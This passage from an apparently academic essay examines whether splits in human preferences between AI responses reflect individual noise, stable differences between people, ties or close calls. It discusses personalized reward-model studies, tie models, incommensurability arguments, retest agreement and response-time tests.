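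*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reports that individual users' rankings of AI models have an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, but rankings estimated from a few votes per user would correlate weakly even if all the users had the same preferences.

### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran the prediction test on both datasets. They started with an existing reward model that turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers. Their method learns a few directions in this space, which may correspond to qualities such as confidence or formatting, and a set of weights for how much each direction counts. The reward that person u gives to response y to prompt x is:

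r(u, x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d(u))

Here e is the list of numbers, V contains the directions, w is the set of weights that everyone shares, and d(u) is how person u's weights differ from w. The weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another likes. The difference between two responses' rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, so d(u) should grow only if the person's choices support it. After fitting the model, the researchers can set every d(u) to zero and count how many new choices the model still predicts.

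For Community Alignment, the researchers used 200 people who had judged responses in English, with a median of 225 pairs each. (Choosing the best of four responses can yield three pairs, so this may represent only about 75 decisions per person.) The original reward model correctly predicted 64 percent of new choices, and the fitted model 67 percent. Setting the personal terms to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. The personal terms still didn't help when the researchers removed the penalty on them, or when they looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

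The shared weights alone predicted 66.6 percent of the choices made by 60 people the model had not seen before. Adding personal weights learned from five pairs per person reduced this to 65.4 percent, and learning them from 50 pairs gave 66.1 percent. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's weights did.

The shared preferences, by contrast, were easy to reproduce. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted weights to each half separately. The weights from one half correctly predicted 67.0 percent of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2 percent for that half's own weights.

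The researchers tested whether the method could detect personal differences by applying it to data with known differences. They first created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities. One shared direction predicted 52 percent of these users' choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 percent. They then altered the numbers for real PRISM responses so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per user, personal weights predicted 88 percent of the choices and shared weights predicted 57 percent.

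These checks show that the method can find strong, simple differences even with little data per person. But the planted preferences were easier to find than real ones are likely to be. Even the weakest one in PRISM was half the size of the typical difference between two responses. The artificial users were perfectly consistent, and the researchers left out pairs on which those users were nearly indifferent. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the reward model represents differently. They also measured only accuracy, which would not distinguish people who prefer the same response with different strength.

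### Studies in which personal information helps

Earlier findings conflict. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites two 2025 papers in which personalized methods beat pooled ones, and another in which pooled methods often did as well or better. The accuracy figures for LoRe, a method introduced in one of the two positive papers, are unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses but not the preferred ones, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. When they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent.

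Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report better results in *P-GenRM*. Their model uses a user's earlier choices to describe what the user seems to want, turns that description into scoring criteria and scores the responses. It correctly predicted 65.3 percent of choices in a version of PRISM, compared with 63.3 percent for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, the figures were 72.7 and 67.2 percent. Accuracy on PRISM rose to 68.1 percent when the model averaged 16 evaluations based on the user's own history and eight based on similar users. Most of this gain came from averaging, since 32 evaluations based on the user alone gave 67.7 percent.

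The comparison favours personalization in two ways. The benchmark contains users whom earlier researchers selected because their choices looked personalizable, and the personalized model reasons in writing while the pooled one only outputs a score. A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the second problem by using OpenAI's o3 model as the judge throughout. On a sample of PRISM, o3 predicted 62.4 percent of choices correctly with no information about the user, and 66.2 percent when it had an inferred profile, the user's own instructions for how an AI should behave and the user's ratings of which qualities matter. But one of those instructions asks for an AI that is kind, respectful and truthful, which would help predict almost anyone's choices. A fairer test would also measure o3's accuracy when it is given another user's instructions.

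*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that differences between people last. The researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The models were one trained on the participant's own 2023 ratings, one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, one given a description of the user in its prompt, and an untuned model. Participants preferred the personalized model's first response 31.8 percent of the time and the pooled model's 28.5 percent. Under Luce's rule, this implies a preference of about 53 percent for the personalized model over the pooled one, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

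After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized model 1.5 points higher on a hundred-point scale, but they did not rank it first significantly more often. When they saw the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. People may therefore have lasting preferences even though tailoring a model to them pleases them only slightly more.

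Some positive results are weaker evidence of how much people differ. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learned the preferences of 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. In comparisons with GPT-4o's responses, the volunteers preferred the personalized ones 67 percent of the time, but a model tuned to their average preferences might have done just as well. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on benchmarks with constructed or simulated users, whose differences were built in.

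### Why the results might differ

Too little data per person could explain the weak results on PRISM. Suppose the average person prefers the longer of two responses half the time and one participant does so 60 percent of the time. With 19 comparisons, the standard error of that participant's share is about 11 percentage points, so the difference would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 225 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about three points. Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, where even the people with the most comparisons showed no gain.

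The responses may also have been too similar for people to express their differences. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PRISM's prompts and an AI judge that always chose the response closer to a given value, such as traditionalism. Although the judge's preference never changed, models trained on its choices among the original responses barely learned it. When the responses were deliberately diverse, the trained models beat the untrained ones on that value roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. Ordinary sampling had produced too few relevant choices. On everyday prompts, only 15 percent of its four-response sets included a traditional response, compared with 60 percent for the diverse method.

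Community Alignment used the diverse method, so similarity between the responses can't fully explain why personal terms added nothing there. The reward model that turned those responses into numbers may still have obscured the differences in values.

A pooled model may also capture some personal differences without knowing who is asking. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues note that a pooled model can learn which preferences tend to go with which prompts. If people who ask for a prayer usually want a religious answer, the model can infer from the prompt much of what it would learn from their history.

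The remaining explanation is that people differ little on most comparisons and that much of the unpredictability comes from individuals being inconsistent. If people pick their usual favourite 80 percent of the time, even perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would predict only 80 percent of choices. But people can disagree deeply on a few questions even if knowing their individual tastes improves average accuracy only slightly. Suppose that on one comparison in 20, 60 percent of people always choose one option and 40 percent always choose the other. A model that learned each person's choice would improve from 60 to 100 percent accuracy on those comparisons, but its overall accuracy would rise by only two percentage points.

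The evidence supports small differences between people in general taste, with larger differences possible on particular topics. It gives little reason to assume that a typical 60 percent preference comes from two groups with stable, opposing preferences, though that could be the case for a question about religion or abortion.

### When several answers are acceptable

People can also pick different responses while agreeing that both are good. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about local life. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of its three responses as acceptable or not, with a short reason. For example, a response could reasonably say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or in 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

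For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. A procedure that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others. One set of responses was the most popular for just 14 prompts but had majority support for 73.

Two or more responses had majority support for 79 percent of prompts, but this mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. They accepted 65 percent of responses. If each judgment had been an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79 percent figure therefore doesn't show that participants' different cultural perspectives led them to accept different responses. Their written reasons are better evidence. Chua and colleagues found that some participants defended the discarded responses from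 a coherent local or practical point of view.

People can also find an answer acceptable without preferring it. Two people may accept both answers about independence while each strongly prefers a different one. But if neither has a strong preference, a forced choice will make them look more divided than they are.

### Different values or different interpretations?

Annotators may want the same things and still disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference in interpretation, and a model that learns what each person means will predict their later choices better even if their values are the same. PRISM participants gave helpfulness, factuality and fluency average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, but they could have had different kinds of help in mind.

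Differential item functioning analysis is a way to look for stable differences between people. Exam designers use it to find unfair questions. A maths problem about cricket may be harder for students who don't know the game, so designers compare students from different groups who did equally well on the rest of the exam. The cricket problem probably measures something besides maths if one group still does worse on it.

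For AI responses, researchers could match annotators on what they value. Suppose a user says that their father has died. Response A explains the paperwork and response B offers comfort. The researchers first measure how much annotators value comfort, using other questions that avoid the word "helpful", such as which of two messages they would rather receive after bad news. They then ask which response is more helpful and fit an equation such as:

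log odds of choosing B = a + b × (value placed on comfort) + c × (group)

Group is coded 0 or 1, and c is its coefficient. If c is close to zero, people who value comfort equally answer alike in both groups. If c is large, the groups answer differently for some reason other than the measured value they place on comfort. Researchers can add an interaction term to check whether the gap changes with how much people value comfort.

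In both cases below, 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 choose B.

| Source of the difference | Group | Members who value comfort highly | Of these, choose B | Of the others, choose B | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 1 | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Values | 2 | 25% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Interpretation | 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Interpretation | 2 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

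In the first case, the gap disappears once we compare people with the same values. In the second, it stays at 20 points, which suggests that group 1 is more inclined to count comfort as help.

A remaining gap doesn't prove that the groups understand the word differently, since they might differ in a value that nobody measured. The method needs some questions that both groups understand in the same way, and it can miss differences in interpretation within a group. Researchers could read annotators' own explanations, which Community Alignment has for 44 percent of its comparisons, to check whether people who chose B were talking about comfort or something else. If the cause is interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question rather than personalizing the model.

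## When is sixty percent a close call?

A choice is a close call when the options differ little in value to the person choosing. We can't tell this from a preference probability of 60 percent alone, so we need a separate measure of value, such as money.

Three other situations can look like a close call:

- People judge a large gap with a lot of noise, as the healthy adults did with plans that differed by $1,000.
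- Members of a group have strong, opposed preferences that partly cancel in the average.
- A person is indecisive, because the options are so different that the person has no settled ranking of them.

The size of a gap is easiest to see when the experimenter sets the values. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them by the length of the line they chose. The longer line was always 240 pixels and worth $10, and each missing pixel cost 33 cents. Each person judged each of 12 pairs five times. When the shorter line was 237 pixels, worth $9, people chose the longer one 59.6 percent of the time. Everyone wanted the longer line, so the split didn't come from different tastes, and a mistake cost at most a dollar. AI responses have no prices, but researchers can change one response by a known amount and see how the choices change.

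### Adding a small improvement

Suppose that A beats B 60 percent of the time in two pairs. One pair has a utility gap of 0.405 and a noise scale of 1, and the other has a gap of 0.0405 and a noise scale of 0.1. A's utility then rises by 0.1 in both pairs. Where the noise scale is 1, the ratio of gap to noise rises from 0.405 to 0.505, and A's share rises to about 62 percent. Where the noise scale is 0.1, the ratio rises to 1.405 and A's share to about 80 percent. A hundred comparisons with the improved A would nearly always distinguish the two pairs.

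If we know what the improvement is worth, we can also calculate the gap. Let m be that value, L the log odds of choosing A before the change, and L⁺ the log odds afterwards. Then:

noise scale = m / (L⁺ − L), and value gap = L × noise scale

We can check the formula against Duffy and Smith's data. When the shorter line was shortened further, from 237 to 233 pixels, the gap in value widened by $1.33 and the longer line's share of choices rose from 59.6 to 74.2 percent. From these figures, the formula gives a noise scale of about $2 and an original gap of 79 cents. The true gap was $1, and the difference is well within sampling error.

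The next table applies the test to the insurance plans, with $50 taken off the yearly price of A's plan.

| Who the people are | A's share before | A's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is $1,000 better off with A; answers are noisy | 60% | 60.5% |
| Everyone is $10 better off with A; answers are slightly noisy | 60% | 92% |
| Sixty are $1,000 better off with A and forty with B; answers are stable | 60% | 60% |
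| Sixty are $10 better off with A and forty with B; answers are stable | 60% | 100% |

A big jump in the share means many of the original choices were close calls, whether individuals were wavering or different people had slightly different needs. If the share hardly moves, most of the choices were not close calls of this kind, but we can't tell whether people are choosing noisily or are firmly divided. The test also depends on people noticing the improvement, and they may miss a $50 discount mentioned in the ninth paragraph of a long response.

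### When a small improvement does not settle the choice

Philosophers use the same test to argue that two options can be unequal in value even though neither is better. In *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds that neither tastes better. Adding a little whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but the person still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet, so the two are not equally tasty.

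The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a similar example in 1986, about a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better would not settle the choice. People made this argument about preferences before they made it about values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce presented a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

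Philosophers disagree about the conclusion. Raz held that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Still others think one option is better but we don't know which.

Noise can produce the same pattern even when the options are equal. Suppose the pie and the sorbet have the same average value, and adding cream to the pie raises its value by 0.1. The noise scale is 0.03 between the two pies, which are easy to compare, and 1 between either pie and the sorbet. The person will choose the pie with cream over the plain pie 97 percent of the time, but over the sorbet only 52.5 percent. The model of He and Natenzon allows the noise to differ between pairs.

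Chang anticipates the objection that the cream falls within the person's margin of error, and suggests adding more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than before. But this only shows that the improvement exceeds the margin of error for comparing two pies. It may still fall within the wider margin for comparing pie with sorbet.

Chang's other, stronger reply is that people have authority over what tastes better to them right now, so there may be no hidden fact for them to get wrong. This counts against the idea that the person doesn't know which dessert tastes better to them, but their taste could still change from one mouthful to the next.

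### Lawyers, artists and extra holidays

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested the argument on people recruited online. Some compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and others compared jobs at two law firms. The researchers then added two days of holiday to one option. Of the 42 people who had said that neither the lawyer's nor the artist's career was better, 79 percent still said so. Of the 92 who had said the same about the two firms, 85 percent now preferred the one with more holiday.

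These results suggest that people treat a choice between very different careers differently from a choice between equals. Fewer people accepted the whole argument. Of the 99 people who compared the two careers, 33 were unmoved by the extra holiday, and only 20 of those 33 also said that a legal career with the extra holiday was better than one without it. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some of the others thought two days too little to matter, or weren't paying attention.

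Messerli and Reuter found it implausible that people had a preference too slight to detect, because the bonus should have made it detectable. But the bonus was two days of holiday, which is very little compared with the difference between being a lawyer and an artist. In another of their studies, people who were undecided between law and architecture wanted about nine extra days on average before they would choose. Two days would therefore not have swayed many of them, even if they had only an imprecise sense of which career they preferred.

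Messerli and Reuter also argued against strict incomparability. If the two careers could not be compared at all, people would choose one only to get the holiday, so those who valued holidays more should have accepted fewer days. The correlation was close to zero (−0.07), but with 71 people, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of about −0.3.

Forced choices with bonuses of different sizes would be a better test of the noise explanation. If people compare careers imprecisely, the share choosing law should rise gradually from the first extra day. If they have no ranking over some range, the share could stay flat until the bonus becomes large.

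### Indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, show how to look for such differences using only a person's choices from pairs and larger menus. They consider three reasons why someone with fixed preferences might choose differently on different occasions:

- Indifference: the person can rank every option, and picks arbitrarily when several are tied for best.
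- Indecisiveness: the person can rank only some of the options, and picks arbitrarily among those that nothing else on the menu clearly beats.
- Experimentation: the person has a full ranking and usually takes the best option, but sometimes tries a worse one.

The examples below adapt theirs to a 60 percent preference. C is a slightly worse version of B. When all three options are available, the person picks A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C never.

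| Reason for the variation | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference between A and B | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Indecisiveness about A | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Experimentation | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the indifference example, A and B both always beat C, as we would expect if they were equal. In the indecisiveness example, B always beats C but A doesn't, so A and B cannot be equal. This is the small-improvement argument again, because B improves on C but still doesn't always beat A.

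In the experimentation example, the person ranks A first, B second and C third, and tries the second-best available option 40 percent of the time. The person sometimes picks C when the only alternative is A or B, but never when both are available. Indecisiveness can't explain this, because if neither A nor B clearly beat C, the person would sometimes choose C from all three.

The tests can rule out an explanation, but they can't confirm one. All three rows are compatible with experimentation, because someone whose favourite is A might choose B 40 percent of the time just to try it. Even splits can sometimes rule experimentation out. If A split exactly fifty-fifty with both B and C, an experimenter would have to rank A level with both, which is impossible if B ranks above C.

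A bigger problem for comparisons of AI responses is that the tests for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on whether a person ever chooses an option. By this standard, someone who picks A over B 99 percent of the time could be indifferent between them. Anyone who follows the Bradley–Terry formula passes the indifference test, since the formula gives every option a nonzero chance of being chosen. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat their tests only as necessary conditions. They also leave out mistakes and changing tastes. To use the tests on annotators, a researcher would first have to decide how rare a choice must be to count as a mistake.

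### What a "no preference" option changes

Duffy and Smith also ran their experiment with a third option, which let a computer flip a coin. For the pair of lines worth $10 and $9, the 565 answers changed as follows.

| | Longer line | Coin flip | Shorter line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 337 | – | 228 |
| Coin flip available | 310 | 88 | 167 |

People did not use the coin flip consistently. On this pair, 51 of the 113 people chose it at least once, but none chose it all five times. They also did not reserve it for close calls. They chose it 19 percent of the time when the lines differed by one pixel, and still 14 percent of the time when the difference was nine pixels and worth $3.

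Statisticians have two standard ways to add ties to the Bradley–Terry model, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. With v for an option's strength, their model is:

P(A wins) = v(A) / (v(A) + θ·v(B))

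P(tie) = (θ² − 1)·v(A)·v(B) / [(v(A) + θ·v(B))·(v(B) + θ·v(A))]

The threshold is the logarithm of θ, so θ = 1 gives a threshold of zero and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

In 1970 Davidson started instead from Luce's axiom, and required the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at v(A)/v(B) when ties are possible. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

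P(A wins) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + 2ν√(v(A)·v(B)))

P(tie) = 2ν√(v(A)·v(B)) / (v(A) + v(B) + 2ν√(v(A)·v(B)))

In Davidson's model, ν controls how common ties are. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the model as "gated" because one step determines whether there is a winner and a separate Bradley–Terry step determines which option wins.

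Chen and colleagues set θ to 3 and ν to 1, so that equally good options tie half the time. With the same settings, a forced-choice preference of 60 percent for A becomes:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share of the wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, forced choice | 60% | – | 40% | 60% |
| Rao–Kupper | 33% | 48% | 18% | 65% |
| Davidson | 30% | 49% | 20% | 60% |

Under Rao–Kupper, the threshold removes a larger proportion of B's wins than of A's, so A's share of the decisive answers is higher than it would be without the threshold. Duffy and Smith's data show this pattern. In all 12 pairs, the longer line had a higher share of the decisive answers than of the forced choices. But this could also happen if poor judges chose the coin flip more often, leaving fewer of their answers among the decisive ones, and Duffy and Smith found some evidence of this.

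*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that some chatbot rankings count a tie as half a win for each side. By that rule, A's score in the table would be 58 percent under Rao–Kupper and 55 percent under Davidson. A ranking could therefore show a smaller lead than a forced choice would for the same preferences.

### What a tie can mean

In both models, ties become more likely as the scores get closer. But an annotator who marks two responses as tied may find them equally good, may be unable to judge them, or may want to finish quickly. For example, two responses that correctly name the capital of France are equal for most purposes, while two long proofs may look the same to someone who can't follow either.

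Duffy and Smith told people that one line was always longer, so people could not choose the coin flip to report that the lines were equal. Lack of effort may explain some of these choices, such as the 12 coin flips on the pair where a mistake cost $10. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because people took longer to choose the coin flip than to choose the wrong line.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three datasets in which users compared answers from two anonymous AI models. Between 30 and 40 percent of the comparisons were draws. Draws were about as common between models with very different ratings as between models with similar ones. They were 37 percent more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 judged easiest and 35 percent more likely on those it judged most objective. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings made the ratings slightly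 better at predicting later results, including later draws.

This is good evidence that we can learn little from a draw about whether two models are equally capable. The two responses may still have been equal in value, since a weak model and a strong one can answer an easy question equally well. A reward model scores responses, so a draw may still be informative for training one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) does this with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

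Ties would be easier to interpret if researchers replaced "no preference" with separate answers such as "equally good" and "I can't tell." They could also let people choose more than one option, as in the experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021). If someone picks both A and B, the researcher can improve A slightly and ask again. A person who found them equal should now pick only A, while someone who was undecided may still pick both.

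### Small gaps with large consequences

Even a true close call can be about something important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small difference in value between options does not make the choice insignificant. Chang gives the example of a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The patient might find the two almost equally bad, but would gain a great deal from a treatment that avoided both.

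The gap is also specific to the person choosing. An annotator who compares two answers about medicines usually won't take either medicine. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of old paint. Response A suggests pouring it down the drain, and response B suggests taking it to a collection point next to the supermarket. Annotators might prefer A 60 percent of the time because it saves a few minutes. The choice is a close call for them, even though people who drink from the river downstream would strongly prefer B.

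## Which measurements separate the readings?

The simplest way to tell inconsistency within individuals from differences between them is to ask the same people the same question again. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A over B. Two people picked at random both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52 percent of the time. This rate is the same whether everyone wavers or everyone has a fixed preference.

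Retest agreement depends on what produces the 60 percent. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, a person's second answer matches their first only as often as a stranger's would, which is 52 percent of the time. If 60 percent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, retest agreement is 100 percent.

### From retest agreement to a split

Most groups will fall somewhere between these extremes. Let p be the probability that a particular person chooses A. That person gives the same answer twice with probability:

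p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Across the group, p has an average of 0.6 and a variance V, which measures how much people differ. The average of p² is then 0.36 + V, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.24 − V. This gives:

retest agreement = 0.52 + 2V, so V = (retest agreement − 0.52) / 2

If we score a choice of A as one and a choice of B as zero, the total variance of a single answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. V is the part that comes from differences between people, and the rest comes from individuals changing their answers. If retest agreement is 68 percent, V is 0.08, so differences between people account for one third of the variance.

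Retest agreement of 68 percent, with differences between people accounting for one third of the variance, fits at least two kinds of group. In the first, one third of the people have fixed preferences and the rest choose A with probability 0.6. In the second, half the people choose A 88 percent of the time and the other half 32 percent of the time. More repeats would distinguish the two groups. After ten answers each, 34 percent of the people in the first group would have answered the same way every time, compared with 15 percent in the second.

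The formula works for any pair if we replace 0.52 with the agreement expected between strangers, which is 0.82 for a pair that splits 90 to 10. A researcher who pools different pairs and subtracts 0.52 from every agreement rate will find stable differences that do not exist. For example, if half the pairs split 60 to 40, half split 90 to 10, and everyone has the same probabilities, average retest agreement will be 0.67.

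The estimate also needs a fairly large sample. If a hundred people answer twice and 68 of them repeat their choice, the 95 percent confidence interval for the between-person share runs from about 14 to 52 percent, even if the 60 percent is known exactly.

### Memory and changes of mind

The formula assumes that each person's two answers are independent draws with the same probability. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. If everyone initially chooses A with probability 0.6, but a third of them remember their first choice and repeat it, retest agreement will be 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.52, or 68 percent. The formula will then attribute a third of the variance to stable differences between people, although there are none.

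Real changes of opinion have the opposite effect. If everyone has a firm preference on both days, but 16 percent switch from A to B between them and another 16 percent switch from B to A, retest agreement is again 68 percent, and the formula counts these changes as wavering. People who deliberately vary their answers also lower agreement, and could push it below 52 percent.

A longer delay gives people more time to forget their first answer, but also to change their minds. Researchers can hide the repeated pair among other tasks, ask afterwards who recognized it, and compare agreement at two delays. They should also swap the order of the responses, so that an annotator who always picks whichever response comes first does not look consistent.

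The three-day retest of ChatGPT answers also found 68 percent agreement, but we can't apply the formula to it because participants could call a pair a tie and the 75 repeats covered many different pairs.

### Splitting heterogeneity in two

Apesteguia and Ballester offer a more general version of this calculation. Their measure of heterogeneity is the chance that two randomly drawn people choose differently, which is 48 percent when a pair splits 60 to 40. With two options, it divides into:

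heterogeneity = average of 2p(1 − p) + 2V

If 60 percent of pooled choices favor one option, the chance that two randomly chosen people answer differently is 48 percent. This total is the average of 2p(1 − p) plus 2V, where p is a person's probability of choosing that option and V is the variance of p across people. The first term is the chance that one person's two answers differ, and the second measures how much p varies between people. With 68 percent retest agreement, the first term is 32 points and the second is 16. Pooled data are enough to calculate the total, but dividing it requires several choices from each person.

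Their three populations all choose x five times in eight and have the same total heterogeneity, but the split within and between people differs. Heterogeneity is entirely within people when they all have the same probability of choosing x, and entirely between people when each person's choice is fixed. In the mixed population, one group chooses x with probability 3/8 and the other with probability 3/4. Heterogeneity there is 13/32 within people and 2/32 between them, so the difference between the groups accounts for only about 13 percent of the total, even though one group chooses x twice as often as the other.

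The measure can also cover many pairs or larger menus. A researcher gives each menu a weight, which may reflect how often it comes up or how important it is.

Apesteguia and Ballester also show how to calculate the heterogeneity that comes from mixing two groups, which can be useful before anyone repeats a question. Suppose that half the annotators live in a country where 70 percent choose A, and half in a country where 50 percent do. The average heterogeneity within each country is 46 points, and the difference between the countries accounts for the other two of the 48 points. If the shares are accurate and would stay the same on another day, at least two points must come from stable differences between people. The figure could be much higher, because people in the same country may also disagree.

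Neither retest agreement nor this measure can identify a close call, because both depend only on choice probabilities and not on the size of the value gap.

### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options that are closer in value, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks as simple as deciding which of two numbers is larger. A slow answer may therefore indicate that the person values the options almost equally.

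Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show how to combine response times with choices. In their model, the difference in utility between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and people decide faster when the difference at that moment is larger, though the researcher doesn't need to know how much faster.

Without response times, a 60 percent preference probability does not establish which option has the higher average utility unless we make assumptions about the noise. In one of their examples, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of $20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain dollar 60 percent of the time. As in Bhatia and Loomes's example, the gamble's utility rises more in bold moods than it falls in cautious ones, and here its average utility is slightly higher than the dollar's. In the model, roughly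 the fastest fifth of the choices would all be for the gamble.

To test whether A has the higher average utility, a researcher counts how often A and B are chosen within each time limit, such as five or ten seconds. If A is chosen at least as often as B within every limit, its average utility is at least as high as B's. This follows because larger utility differences produce faster choices, so differences above any given size must favour A at least as often as B. In the gamble example, the certain dollar is chosen less often than the gamble within the early limits, so the test is inconclusive. A researcher who assumed symmetric noise would have reached the wrong conclusion.

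With a 60 percent split, A can pass the test even if the people who choose B are somewhat quicker. For instance, if 20 percent of the people who choose A answer within ten seconds, up to 30 percent of those who choose B can do so too. Data from Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model with normal noise, or the drift-diffusion model always pass, so the test loses no accuracy if one of those models is true.

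If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two pairs has the larger average value gap. Suppose A is worth $100 more than B on average, and the difference falls below zero on 40 percent of occasions. By symmetry, it exceeds $200 on another 40 percent. Those occasions produce the fastest choices of A, and they make up two thirds of all choices of A. The time by which two thirds of the choices of A have been made therefore corresponds to a difference of $200, twice the average gap. If this time is shorter for another pair that also splits 60 to 40, that pair has the larger average gap.

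This comparison assumes that people always take the same time to act on a given difference in value. If so, the healthy adults, whose plans differ by $1,000, would answer faster than the people near the break-even point. But whatever causes the healthy adults' mistakes should also slow them down. The opposite problem arises when a difference in value is tiny but obvious, as when one of two responses has a spelling mistake and anyone can quickly choose the other.

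Reading time is another obstacle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to separate decision time from time spent reading or thinking through consequences. Two 600-word responses take about five minutes to read, so a few seconds of hesitation are hard to detect. Reading time also makes comparisons between pairs of different lengths unreliable, though a fixed reading time does not affect the test within a single pair because it delays choices of A and B equally.

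The test can also fail within a pair if people who read carefully reach a different conclusion from people who skim. Suppose fifty annotators skim for 20 seconds and forty of them choose A, while fifty others read for five minutes and only twenty choose A. Overall, A wins 60 to 40 and is ahead at every time limit, so it passes the test even though most careful readers prefer B. In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Rubinstein collected several thousand answers from students and lecture audiences and found that response times differed between answers. He suggests that instinctive choices take less time than those that require reasoning. A fast answer may therefore reflect instinct rather than a strong preference.

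Response times do not show whether the variation is within one person's answers or between people, because the same model applies to both. If people with equally strong preferences take equally long to answer on average, a population that passes the test gets more total utility from A than from the alternative.

### Stated strength

Researchers can also ask people how much better one response is than the other. Suppose sixty annotators call A slightly better and forty call B much better. A forced choice would record only A's lead, but the strength ratings would also show that the minority may care more.

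Whether B is better on average depends on how much more "much better" counts than "slightly better". If it counts twice as much, B leads by 80 points to 60. If it counts 1.2 times as much, A leads by 60 to 48. We can't determine the right ratio from the annotators' answers.

The ratio may also differ between people. One annotator may call a response "much better" because it has fewer typos, while another uses the phrase only when the other response is dangerous. Researchers could rescale each person's answers to have the same average and spread, but this would erase real differences in how much people care.

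It is better to have everyone judge the same few reference pairs. One pair might differ only by a typo, and another might give the correct dose of a medicine in one version and ten times that dose in the other. Researchers can then place each person's other answers between these two. This still assumes that people agree on how serious the reference differences are.

"Much better" can also mean that the annotator is very sure. Two separate questions would be clearer: how confident are you, and how much would it matter if you got the other response? The people near the break-even point should say that they are unsure and that it matters little. The healthy adults should also be unsure, but might recognize that the wrong insurance plan could be expensive. They may not be able to say how expensive, because they have trouble with the same figures when choosing a plan.

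### How many repeats does a ranking need?

Two answers per person are enough to estimate how much people differ, but may not be enough to find out which option is better on average. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times users must repeat a comparison before a researcher can rank AI models by average utility. They let preferences differ freely between users and tasks, and assume each user follows Bradley–Terry on each task.

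Because one answer per person reveals only the average probability of choosing A, the researcher needs repeated answers to estimate each person's log odds, which can be written as an endless sum:

log odds = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

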